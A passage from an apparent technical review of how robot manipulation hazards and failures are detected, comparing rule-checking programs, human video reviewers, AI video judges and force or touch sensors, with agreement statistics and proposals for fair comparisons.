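|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scene | 73 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 97.5% | 0.82 |
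| Along the way | 54 | 3 | 1 | 22 | 95.0% | 0.88 |
| Final scene | 33 | 2 | 1 | 44 | 96.3% | 0.92 |
| All | 160 | 7 | 2 | 71 | 96.3% | 0.91 |

The bottom row gives a precision of 160/167, or 95.81%, and a recall of 160/162, or 98.77%, as published. The observed agreement is (160 + 71)/240 = 0.9625. The program flagged 69.6% of the episodes and people flagged 67.5%. If they had flagged episodes independently at those rates, both would have flagged 0.696 × 0.675 = 47.0% of the episodes and both would have passed 0.304 × 0.325 = 9.9%, for a chance agreement of 0.569. Kappa is therefore (0.9625 − 0.569)/(1 − 0.569), or about 0.91.

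The starting-scene tasks have the highest agreement and the lowest kappa. People called 73 of those 80 episodes unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have agreed with them 91% of the time. That leaves only seven episodes for testing whether the program recognises safe behaviour. If the people were right, it wrongly flagged two of them. The program flagged 94%, 71% and 44% of the sampled episodes in the three groups, close to its averages of 91%, 71% and 50% over the whole benchmark, so these results need little reweighting.

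Kappa does not show whether the program or the human label was right in the nine disagreements. In the seven cases that only the program flagged, it may have measured a contact too slight to see, or its threshold may have been badly chosen. Someone would have to replay those episodes with the contact data on screen to find out. The 0.91 also does not show whether two people would have agreed with each other, since it compares the program with a human label.

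### An audit with the verdict on screen

Huang and colleagues first ran their program on human demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot to a successful finish. Many violations there would probably have been false alarms. On RoboCasa365, the program flagged 0.73% of rule checks in the demonstrations, compared with 6.6% for the learned policies. On LIBERO, it flagged 0.10% and 0.8%, respectively. A reviewer then examined all 81 violations flagged in the demonstrations, along with 19 checks that the program had passed, and confirmed all 100 verdicts.

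This reviewer's task was to confirm or dispute the program's verdict, using a page that showed a timeline of the verdict and every signal that led to it, with the first offending frame marked. This is a very good way to find programming errors, because the reviewer can see why the program flagged a violation. The reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence that an independent viewer would have called the same moment a violation, because a person who reads "forbidden contact, frame 212" and then sees the gripper near a bowl has a strong reason to agree.

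The 81 confirmed violations support the claim that the program rarely raises false alarms on demonstrations, but the other 19 verdicts are very weak evidence about misses. With no errors in 19 random checks, the error rate among passed checks could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. Even a much lower rate would matter, because violations are so rare in demonstrations. If the program wrongly passed 1% of the checks, it would have missed more violations than it found, and 19 random checks would reveal none of those errors more than 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the 19 as a small spot-check and base their claim on the false alarms.

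Huang and colleagues also used these verdicts to test their 20-frame limit on forbidden contacts. Agreement fell to 75% at 40 frames, so a limit that long is too lenient and would excuse contacts that the reviewer had accepted as violations. But the reviewer had confirmed verdicts made with the 20-frame limit, so agreement at 20 frames is 100% by definition and gives little evidence that 20 frames is short enough. A forbidden contact of 15 frames passed the program's check, and the audit included only 19 passed checks, so the reviewer probably saw few such contacts or none. To set the limit from human judgment, researchers would have to show reviewers contacts of many lengths without any verdict attached.

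### Agreement on harder cases

In the household benchmark, the majority vote of the three students matched the program's answer on 98 of the 100 episodes, with a kappa of 0.96. Each student agreed with the program on 97 to 99 episodes. Agreement among the students was also 0.96, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges. These results are stronger evidence than the audit by Huang and colleagues because the students could not see the program's answer.

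Both disagreements involved details that were hard to see on video. In one episode, a wine bottle stuck out a few millimetres over the edge of a cabinet. The program measured this, but the students did not see it. In the other, the arm blocked the view of a tissue box next to a lit candle during the last frames. The students assumed the box had touched the candle, but the simulator recorded no contact.

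Agreement is high partly because the harms are simple. The simulator doesn't model fire, heat or breakage, so the program checks for a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proxy for harm. People and the program agree about where the box is, not about whether it burned.

Yang and colleagues give a better idea of where human judgment becomes uncertain. Two annotators looked for five kinds of physical error in 761 videos made by video generators. These are the counts before discussion:

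| Physical error | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Flagged by both | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moves without plausible contact | 345 | 319 | 295 | 90.3% | 0.80 |
| Object appears, vanishes or duplicates | 191 | 190 | 170 | 94.6% | 0.86 |
| One solid passes through another | 152 | 197 | 130 | 88.3% | 0.67 |
| Part of the robot changes shape | 512 | 509 | 456 | 85.7% | 0.68 |
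| Object changes shape or appearance | 287 | 256 | 228 | 88.6% | 0.75 |

The annotators agreed most about objects that appear or vanish, and least about solids that pass through each other. At least one annotator flagged 219 videos for solids passing through each other, but both flagged only 130 of these (59%). For objects that move without contact, the share was 80%. An overlap between two solids may last only a few frames and occupy a small part of the image. If annotator B was right every time, annotator A missed a third of the overlaps.

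These rates don't carry over directly to filmed episodes, because cups don't melt into tables in real footage. But judging whether a gripper has sunk into a cup is much like judging whether it has brushed against one. If the hazards include light contacts, researchers should expect agreement closer to the rate in the third row than to Chang and colleagues' 98%.

### What people notice and what they miss

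People are good at recognising when a setting makes an ordinary action dangerous. Chang and colleagues also showed the three students still images of their scenes, each with an instruction, and asked whether carrying it out would put a person, an animal or property in danger. In 34 of the 91 hazardous scenes, the original instruction was an ordinary request such as "turn on the stove", and only the image revealed the danger. All three answered yes for all 364 hazardous pairs of scene and instruction, and no for all 12 harmless pairs. The researchers had built the scenes to be clear-cut, and AI models do well on them too. When asked a similar question, Gemini 3.8 Flash called 98.9% of the hazardous instructions risky. A more distinctive advantage of human reviewers is that they don't need a rule written in advance. A person who sees a robot set a full glass on a stack of wobbling plates can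 object even if no list of hazards mentions plates.

People also judge an episode by what the robot seems to be trying to do. An object that leaves the gripper above a shelf could be a drop or a slightly imprecise release, and a viewer who has followed the arm's path can usually tell which. Huang and colleagues' program has to infer this from the fingers and what is supporting the object. The apparent intention can also mislead reviewers, who may excuse an unstable grip because they believe the robot is about to let go.

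Video is much worse evidence for brief contacts, narrow clearances and force. A contact that lasts 20 milliseconds can fall between two frames of ordinary video. Chang and colleagues had a related problem with their own program, which originally checked for contact only at the end of each control step. A closing door can hit an animal and knock it away within one step, so the program missed the contact. It now checks about 25 times per step, far more often than a video could show. Force is even harder to judge from video, since fingertips resting on a table look much the same as fingertips pressing into it.

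### Rare hazards

Violations were common in all these audits' samples. People labelled 68% of Luo and colleagues' sample unsafe, and 81% of the verdicts Huang and colleagues' reviewer saw were violations. Chang and colleagues' 98% agreement and kappa of 0.96 imply that between a third and two-thirds of their 100 episodes contained the harm. A person who watches a reasonably good robot all day sees violations far less often. People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

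Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more when targets are present 10% of the time or less.

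Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a single session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the same cancers in routine work than in that session.

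The closest experiment to watching a robot used road videos. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analysed tests in which drivers watched dashboard clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each showed a hazard that required an immediate response. In most of the tests, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other. When the drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often in the 4% session. The miss rate rose by 12 percentage points for that quarter and by 32 for the least dangerous quarter.

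Without feedback, the effect was much smaller. That is mildly encouraging, because people who label robot episodes rarely get feedback. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), participants also got no feedback and still missed rare targets more often. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the images. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. People who watch long runs of uneventful robot episodes will probably miss accidents for the same reason, and short sessions should help.

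These experiments don't predict an exact miss rate for robot videos. Most used still images that stay on the screen until the viewer responds, whereas a hazard in a video passes, though a reviewer who can replay the video gets more time to see it. The effect may also be absent when the task is easy, as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found with a fairly simple search for lesions. A toppled bottle may be obvious however rarely it happens, but rarity is more likely to make reviewers miss slight contacts and slow slips.

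People can recognise a hazard that nobody listed once they notice it, but asking them to look for "anything dangerous", a very broad category, does not guarantee that they will notice it. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific targets and broadly defined categories at the same time. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and only 5% of the specific ones.

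Few remedies have worked well. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. The most promising is to mix in images with known targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 such images to 250 ordinary ones and told participants after each known target whether they had found it. Participants then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, with no increase in false alarms. An earlier version, which showed the known targets in a single burst, did raise false alarms. The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the known ones, so clips of falling mugs would probably not help reviewers find light collisions. The known clips would at least show how many hazards each reviewer misses.

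A second reviewer is a more familiar safeguard than known cases, but Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect as mixed. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is subtitled "Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening", so inserting known cases is not clearly better than adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the hazards, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent, but close to 30% when the same hazards are hard for everyone.

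### What inspection costs in time

Episodes in Luo and colleagues' benchmark have a time limit of 50 to 90 seconds, depending on the task. If every episode ran to its limit, one person would need 3.3 to 6 hours to watch the 240 sampled episodes once, plus time for replays. The full evaluation had 34,920 episodes (97 tasks, four policies, three kinds of prompt and 30 runs of each combination). Watching all of those once would take 485 to 873 hours on the same assumption, or about three to five months of full-time work. Having two people review every episode independently would double the total hours.

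Short clips take much less time to rate. For the road videos, 48 drivers each rated 1,376 clips in two sessions of about 45 minutes, or roughly four seconds per clip. Most of that time was spent making the decision and using the controls. People could rate clips of single action chunks almost as quickly, but a viewer who sees only one second of an episode lacks the context that makes human judgment valuable.

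Software can shorten the review by flagging suspicious moments. In the generated videos of Yang and colleagues, the frames their detector flagged were typically within seven frames of those an annotator had marked. Reviewers should see such flags only after the blind viewing, when they look into disagreements, because the flags reveal the software's results.

When review time is limited, reviewers often learn the most from episodes that the program passed. If they find no hazard in 300 randomly chosen passed episodes, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all passed episodes contain a hazard that the reviewers could have recognised. At 50 to 90 seconds per episode, this check takes one reviewer about 4 to 8 hours. If reviewers miss 30% of rare hazards, as the baggage-screening observers did, the upper limit rises to about 1.4%.

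## Failures that camera images do not show

A reviewer may pass a bad episode because they overlooked something in the video or because the video didn't show it. A replay, a second reviewer or a better AI model can correct an oversight, but none of them helps if a plug resting on the rim of its socket looks the same on camera as one pushed all the way in.

An error rate alone doesn't show whether the judge misread the images or the images didn't show the outcome. Suppose the images look identical for a share u of both successes and failures. Any judge can only guess on those episodes, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 1 − u/2. A score of 0.60 could come from a perfect judge if the images don't show the outcome in 80% of episodes, or from a poor judge if they always show it.

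To tell missing evidence from overlooked evidence, Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, caused failures on purpose in simulation and trained small classifiers to name the cause from each sensor's data. If a classifier succeeds, and still succeeds with new camera angles and table colours, the evidence must be in the data. In one group of failures, the robot could not find its target, for instance because something hid it or the light was dim. A classifier named the right cause from images 91% of the time. Six general vision-language models, all fairly small, overlooked such evidence in frames from the same kind of episode, and none named the right cause more than 42% of the time, even when it had to pick one.

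In another group of failures, an object slipped out during a lift because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A classifier using wrist forces and gripper readings identified the cause 98.6% of the time. A series of increasingly powerful classifiers using images levelled off at 54.5%, compared with 34.7% for always naming the most common cause. This is weaker evidence that the images lack the information, since a better classifier might still find it. Pathak and Krishna also acknowledge that the contrast is partly due to the simulator, which doesn't draw friction or weight, while a real video may show an arm sagging under a load. These results concern the cause of the fall, although a viewer can usually see that the object fell.

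### False successes in two simulated tasks

A false success is an episode that the robot's own check logs as a success although the task failed, unlike an unsafe success, in which the robot does reach the goal. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured how many false successes a detector could recover from joint data and how many from a camera image.

Bedi had a simulated two-armed robot try to pass a cube from one arm to the other or insert a peg into a socket. He shifted and turned the objects slightly, varied their friction, and let a scripted controller run. For each task, he kept 500 episodes that had passed the robot's own check, which used only its joint readings. According to the simulator's object positions, 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed.

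One detector used 39 statistics of the joints' speed. The other used three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and its area in pixels.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 3% |
| Cube transfer | Image | 99% | 1% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 19% |
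| Peg insertion | Image | 94% | 1% |

Each test set had 150 episodes. The insertion figures imply 48 false successes, of which the joint data revealed 31 and the image 45.

Bedi treats the joint-data figures as upper bounds, partly because the simulation has no sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average speed feature was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group, was 0.99. That is normally a large effect, but here it was large only because the spread was about 0.001. Noise that added a spread of 0.01 to that feature would reduce d to about 0.1, making the two groups almost impossible to tell apart. In the next 100 steps, the averages differed by nearly 4%, which a real sensor might detect, so noise would not necessarily erase the whole signal.

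The other reason is the scripted controller. It knows the peg's true position and steers towards it, so a displaced peg changes the arm's path, and that change correlates with whether the insertion succeeds. A learned policy working from camera images might move the arm quite differently. The same problem may affect the cube task. Bedi attributes the 97% to the load, since an arm that isn't carrying the cube moves differently, but the speeds already differed in the first 100 steps. The detector may have partly inferred the cube's starting position from the arm's approach.

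The image detector's 94% also applies only to narrow conditions. The only insertion failure that occurred was a peg that did not end up seated near the socket, which is much easier to see than a peg that stops a millimetre short. The detector was also given the object's colour and had trained on the same task from the same camera. The study used a single random seed. Adding force readings to the joint-data detector did not measurably improve it.

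### Thirteen video judges

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested judges on far more varied footage. They asked 13 AI models whether each of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. The footage from 12 of the sources showed physical robots, and about three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. The labels came from the original sources, often from someone present during the attempt.

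Six of the models were general-purpose: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Two were trained for robot work, and five for failure detection. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. None of the five failure-detection models beat the general model it was built from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, correctly labelled all 30 failures in a balanced set, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test set in which 80% of the episodes were failures.

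The source of the footage mattered as much as the model. These are balanced accuracies for six of the sources:

| Source | Content | Cameras | Best judge | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Staged grasping and positioning errors | External | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | External, wrist | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| RoboReward | Mixed tasks | One, varies | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench | Stacking, inserting, clipping, folding | Overhead, front, wrist | 0.78 | 0.60 |
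| RH20T | Human-steered arms, many skills | External, wrist | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembly on a standard task board | Two external, wrist | 0.60 | 0.52 |

On REASSEMBLE, the contact-heavy assembly source, no judge scored above 0.60. With only 124 clips, the best judge's true score could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.69, and some reruns with other settings reached 0.61 to 0.65. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when the outcome depends on which object moved, but come close to guessing when it depends on whether two things touched. They base this on reading examples rather than counting failures by type, because the sources share no list of failure types. Judges may also need to know the task board's particular parts.

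Among the errors reviewed, Gemma often scored failures as successes. In one clip, a toy sits at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's written reasoning includes the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but doesn't settle it before scoring a success. In another, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma's answer places the apple in the bowl, though the bowl is visibly empty in every later frame. Three cameras filmed a failed attempt to pick up grapes. The grapes seem to be between the fingers from one angle, but the other two views show them still on the table, and Gemma's answer followed the first view. The apple and the grapes are clear cases of overlooked evidence. More reasoning didn't obviously help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

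The video judge in *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on world models for robots, leans towards failure instead. Its verdicts matched people's on 78 of 100 real clips, and it recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of mainly one model. Because a lean towards success means missed failures, anyone who uses a video judge as a safety check needs to measure which way it leans.

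They also tried cropping the images. A model received four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a box around the region that should show whether the task had succeeded. The judge then received only that region from fixed cameras, but full images from wrist cameras and other moving cameras. Cropping raised Gemini's mean balanced accuracy by about 2.4 points. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On REASSEMBLE, it corrected 12 and made 9 wrong.

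With Gemma as the judge, cropping the image to the box raised the score from 0.768 to 0.787, and blacking out everything outside the box raised it almost as much, to 0.784. Cropping might help by preserving detail that a model loses when it shrinks a large image, but blacking out adds no detail, so Gemma must have overlooked visible evidence in the verdicts that blacking out corrected. The small gain doesn't prove that the remaining errors come from missing evidence, because a model may still misread the right region.

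### Newer models and unclear clips

Nobody seems to have published FailBench scores for newer models. The nearest evidence is in *RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026), which scored several of them on episodes from two of the same collections, ArmnetBench and Robometer. The RoboJev model is an open model fine-tuned on about 52,600 recorded episodes. It takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, while the general-purpose models were given four frames from the main camera.

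| Judge | ArmnetBench, 268 episodes | Robometer, 459 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

On ArmnetBench, the newer general models score far above the best FailBench judge's 78%, and they used fewer images. On Robometer, they score slightly below Gemini 3 Flash's 83%. However, FailBench's sample was probably easier because it left out Robometer's partly finished attempts and one robot with a moving camera. RoboJev's training helped on the robot it had seen, but its base model scored 79.4% on Robometer with the same images. Neither collection tests contact-heavy assembly as REASSEMBLE does, so nobody knows whether the newer models would score above 0.60 there.

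For Chen's third test set, one person watched 200 clips that robot owners had put online, one from each of 200 datasets, and marked 65 of them as unclear. On the other 135, the four general models in the table and RoboJev were right 93% to 94% of the time. That accuracy applies only to the two-thirds of clips in which this person could see the outcome. Another viewer might have been able to judge some of the 65, or might have marked other clips as unclear.

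Chen lists several ways a video can miss the outcome. The target may be out of view, as often happens with a wrist camera, or the recording may stop too early. Sampling can also remove evidence that the camera captured. Ten frames from a 60-second episode are nearly seven seconds apart, which is enough time for a gripper to knock a cup or for a spill to begin and end behind the arm. Chen warns that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes the detector a safety monitor.

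### Contact, frame by frame

*RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots follow detailed instructions, such as opening a laptop by the left side of its lid. In a side experiment, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 32 frames from each of 63 recorded attempts and asked whether there was contact and, if so, where in the image. The model could decline to answer. They then compared its answers with the simulator's exact record of contact.

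Astra answered yes or no for 72.0% of the frames and was right in 98.3% of those, so it answered 70.7% of all frames correctly. Gemma often labeled unclear FailBench footage a success, whereas Astra mostly abstained. The difference may be due as much to the option of abstaining as to the model.

Locating the contact was much harder. The simulator recorded contact in 1,129 of the frames, and Astra gave a point in the image for 113 of them, or 10%. In 73 frames every contact lay outside the picture, so the image could not show it. At least 943 more had a contact point within the picture, but Astra gave no answer. The fingers or the object probably hid the point in some of these frames, and Astra may have overlooked it in others, but the published figures don't separate the two cases.

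A human annotator did a related task on the same 63 attempts, marking when the robot first visibly touched each object it handled. The annotator marked 95 of the 99 contacts the simulator had recorded, with an average timing error of 1.3 seconds. But when the annotator repeated some of the work at least a day later, without seeing the earlier marks, the two sets of times differed by only 0.05 seconds.

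Such consistent marks suggest that carelessness did not cause most of the 1.3-second delay. Part of the delay arose because the annotator looked for contact while the object was being handled, whereas the simulator recorded the first touch of any kind. The delay matters for training a predictor because an action chunk often lasts about a second, so a label 1.3 seconds late could attach the hazard to the wrong chunk.

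### What is known about people

The models' FailBench scores point to footage that may contain little visual evidence, but they do not measure how well people would do, because FailBench has no human baseline. A person might see at once that the bowl is empty, but might do no better than the models at telling whether a connector is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the clips and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Their check suggests that a person can follow most of the remaining clips, although they already had a label for each clip they inspected.

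No published study seems to have shown people the contact-heavy clips without labels and scored their answers. The students who matched a simulator's record on 98 of 100 household episodes were judging harms that are much easier to see. The closest human comparison for contact is the annotator in *RoboInF*, but timing a touch in a full video is a different task from answering yes or no about single frames, so we can't use that result to rank the annotator against Astra.

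In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged the same 400 robot actions from the same frames. GPT-6 Astra matched the human outcome label for 79% of the actions and Claude Fable 5.2 for 78%. Because the human labels served as the truth, these figures measure only agreement, and human accuracy is unknown. When the annotators reviewed the actions on which Astra had disagreed with them, they accepted its judgment in most cases, typically because the action had failed in two ways and they had named one while Astra had named the other.

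In the same study, each action came with a short statement of what it was meant to achieve, which camera images cannot show. For example, fingers that close on nothing could be a missed grasp or a deliberate test of the gripper. Without the statement, Astra's agreement with the human labels fell to 25%, and it classified most actions as unverifiable.

Testing people directly would be fairly simple because REASSEMBLE's clips are already labeled. Several viewers could judge the 124 clips from the same three cameras, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. If they scored much higher than 0.60, the models would be failing to use information in the images, but if they scored no higher, there would be a strong case for adding another sensor.

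### Choosing what to add

In the robot actions that Du and colleagues analysed, three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed, usually because the fingers caught only an edge of the object or closed beside or above it. The arm may hide this from a camera across the table, so a wrist camera is the obvious addition. In *MVR* (2026), which used video scores as rewards to train simulated robots, adding a wrist view clearly helped on tasks such as unplugging a peg but did not raise average success over ten tasks. REASSEMBLE's clips were still the hardest even though they include a wrist view, perhaps because a held part often hides the place where it meets the board.

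For small parts, the camera may need to be near the target. *ReTrace* (2026) used an extra camera close to the socket to check whether a plug's pins were fully in or hovering above it. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a Micro USB plug covered so few pixels that the model controlling the robot could not determine from the image whether the plug sat on the right surface or had jammed. Once a peg enters its hole, no outside camera can see its tip, so the system in *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion* (2025) also checks whether the arm has reached the position expected when the peg is inserted. This check needs no new sensor, but it can conflict with the camera check.

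Force or touch sensors are useful for failures that barely change the camera image, such as fingertips pressing too hard on a table, a plug jamming, or a bottle starting to slide through the fingers. A sudden change in grip force can show that the bottle is slipping before it falls. Touch sensors also work where cameras can't see, such as inside an opaque bag where a robot must find a marker, one of the tasks in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026). They provide little information about an object that topples elsewhere on the table. The judge must also be able to interpret the readings. When Pathak and Krishna gave their six models the force data as ten lines of text, four did better than always naming the most common cause, but the best was right only 54% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the small classifier trained on that data.

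The easiest addition is to check again later. Du and colleagues judged a grasp partly from frames of the lift that followed, because closed fingers look much the same whether the hold is firm or poor. If the object rises with the gripper, the grasp worked. Waiting a few seconds after a placement likewise shows whether a cup tips over once the fingers let go. This check comes too late to stop the cup from tipping, and later images won't show a light collision that moved nothing.

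Before buying a sensor, a developer can take recorded episodes with known outcomes, black out everything except the part of the image where the task succeeds or fails, and have both a model and a person judge them again. If either judges them correctly, the cameras are good enough and the problem is in the original judging or cropping. If the person still can't tell a seated plug from a jammed one, a better video model probably can't either.

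## Comparing the predictor, the human viewer and the recorded outcome

On Shan and colleagues' 300 test cases, two human annotators agreed with the recorded outcomes 97.3% of the time. Safe-Guard, the study's hazard monitor, flagged 94 of the 100 hazards and 10 of the 200 safe cases, which is 94.7% agreement. These figures can't show that people are better judges than the predictor, because the annotators labelled the cases from video of the executed movement. Safe-Guard had to forecast the outcome from the camera views before the movement, the arm's state, the proposed commands and its own predicted images of the result.

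### The human audit of the labels

The test cases also suit people who judge from video, because Shan and colleagues set a high threshold to keep only events that are clear in the recording. The program adds up the force over the whole contact and ignores any total below 1 newton-second. A contact lasting a tenth of a second must therefore average at least 10 newtons to count, eight times the force that counts in the training labels. On 300 random cases from the wider dataset, the annotators agreed with the labels slightly less often, in 95.7% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90.

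In all eight disagreements on the test cases, the annotators had flagged a grazing contact that the program had passed. A third annotator agreed with the program. The dispute was therefore probably about whether such a light touch counts as a hazard, not whether it happened.

More surprisingly, the annotators caught all 100 hazards. Shan and colleagues note that the cameras often miss contacts between parts of the robot and show only part of the mug rack's post. Either the annotators had video that showed more than those cameras did, or they inferred some contacts from how the arms moved.

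The audit also provides little evidence about the most doubtful cases. GPT-6-Astra, an AI model, reviewed the cases that the labelling rules left ambiguous and settled 81% of them. On a sample of 100, its labels matched those of two people 88% of the time. The researchers removed the cases it did not settle, about 330, most of them gradual slips. Only 712 hazardous cases built as gradual slips remain in the dataset, so the researchers may have removed a large share of the hardest ones.

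### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test has separate rounds for forecasting and reporting. In the forecasting round, people see what the predictor sees: the current camera views, a drawing of the gripper's planned path and perhaps the imagined pictures. They then say whether the movement will cause a hazard. Shan and colleagues prepared this kind of material for AI models, but nobody seems to have tried it on people. In the reporting round, people watch video of the same movements and say whether a hazard occurred. These should be different people, because anyone who made a forecast might defend it.

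Predictions, human judgments and recorded outcomes all need to be based on the same written definition of harm, including its time limit. In the 300 cases, a fall counts only if it happens within half a second of the gripper's release. A viewer who sees the cup fall two seconds after release will label the episode differently from the program, even though both labels accurately describe what happened.

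Each judgment should also specify the event and when it began. Two judgments of "hazard" can match even if one refers to a collision and the other to a dropped object. Safe-Guard scores each command separately, so its timing can be checked. For 78% of the hazards it detected in a validation set, the highest-scoring command was within two commands of the recorded event. In the other 22%, the alarm was correct but may have identified the wrong moment.

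The developer fixes the predictor's threshold in advance, and each verdict is reached without access to the others. Alarms must not stop the robot unless a simulator can replay the rejected chunks afterwards. Shan and colleagues used a simulator to replay the 208 chunks that Safe-Guard rejected in 160 trials and found that 47 were hazardous. They also replayed 400 of the roughly 3,640 accepted chunks and found two more hazards. Scaled to all accepted chunks, that suggests about 18 missed hazards and a detection rate of 72%. With only two misses observed, the true rate could lie between about 40% and 90%, so a fair comparison needs outcomes for many more of the accepted chunks.

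### The eight combinations of verdicts

The predictor, the human viewer and the recorded outcome each label an episode "hazard" or "safe", so eight combinations are possible. No published study seems to report all three labels for every episode. Luo and colleagues compared a program with human viewers but had no predictor, and Bedi compared a detector with simulator outcomes but had no human viewers. Shan and colleagues come closest, with all three labels for the same 300 cases, but they publish them as two separate comparisons.

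Those two comparisons nearly determine the full table. The annotators flagged all 100 recorded hazards, so Safe-Guard's 94 detections and 6 misses fall in known rows. Of the 200 safe cases, the annotators flagged 8 and Safe-Guard flagged 10. The only unknown is how many cases both of them flagged, which the table calls x. (It treats the two annotators as one viewer.)

| Predictor | Viewer | Recorded outcome | Cases | Likely explanation | How to settle it |
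|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hazard | Hazard | 94 | A real hazard | Check that all three mean the same event |
| Alarm | Hazard | Safe | x | The rules omit this harm, or a limit is too high | Replay with contact data, then review the rule |
| Alarm | Safe | Hazard | 0 | The hazard was too slight or hidden from the camera | Force readings or another camera angle |
| Alarm | Safe | Safe | 10 − x | A false alarm or a near miss | Replay with objects moved slightly |
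| No alarm | Hazard | Hazard | 6 | A missed hazard, or one that an earlier chunk caused | Replay with the arm held still |
| No alarm | Hazard | Safe | 8 − x | The viewer misread the video, or the rules have a gap that the predictor learned | A second panel, then contact data |
| No alarm | Safe | Hazard | 0 | A subtle hazard or a simulator error | Check the physics, or use force readings |
| No alarm | Safe | Safe | 182 + x | Safe, or a hazard that all three missed | Extra sensors on a random sample |

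If Safe-Guard and the annotators had flagged safe cases independently, x would probably be 0 or 1. It could well be higher, because Safe-Guard learned from labels that count much lighter contacts as hazards. The value of x matters if a developer decides that the annotators were right to count grazing contacts, which would bring the number of hazards to 108. With x = 8, Safe-Guard would have detected 102 of them (94%) and raised two false alarms. With x = 0, it would have detected 94 (87%) and raised ten. Showing the recordings of the ten false alarms to a few new viewers could establish which value is closer.

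The coffee-can episode would fall in the second row if the goal checker supplied the recorded outcome and the predictor raised an alarm. A replay would show the bottle losing its support, and the remedy would be a new rule.

Most disagreements about contact can be settled in a simulator, which can repeat the movement exactly and show the forces. People still have to judge whether a light touch should count as harm, and the simulated physics may be wrong, as in the contact artifacts that Zhou and colleagues found. Nobody can repeat a movement exactly on a physical arm, so researchers have to record the force, touch and camera data during the original episode.

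A second panel is most useful when it is clear what happened in an episode but not whether it counts as harm. Its members should first judge the video without knowing that anyone disagreed about it, then judge the episode again after seeing the sensor data. If their answer changes, the video didn't show enough to judge the episode. If they still disagree after seeing the data, the definition of harm needs revision.

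Rechecking only the episodes where the predictor and the reference disagree biases the predictor's measured accuracy upward. Each change to the reference turns one of the predictor's errors into a correct verdict, so its measured accuracy can only rise. The panel also never sees errors that the predictor shares with the reference. It therefore has to review a random sample of the agreements too, mixed in with the disagreements.

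### When human labels are the reference

On physical robots, human verdicts often replace the recorded outcome. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model runs a robot by calling navigation and manipulation tools. A separate evaluator, the general-purpose model Qwen3.7-Plus, judges whether each manipulation has succeeded, has failed or is still in progress.

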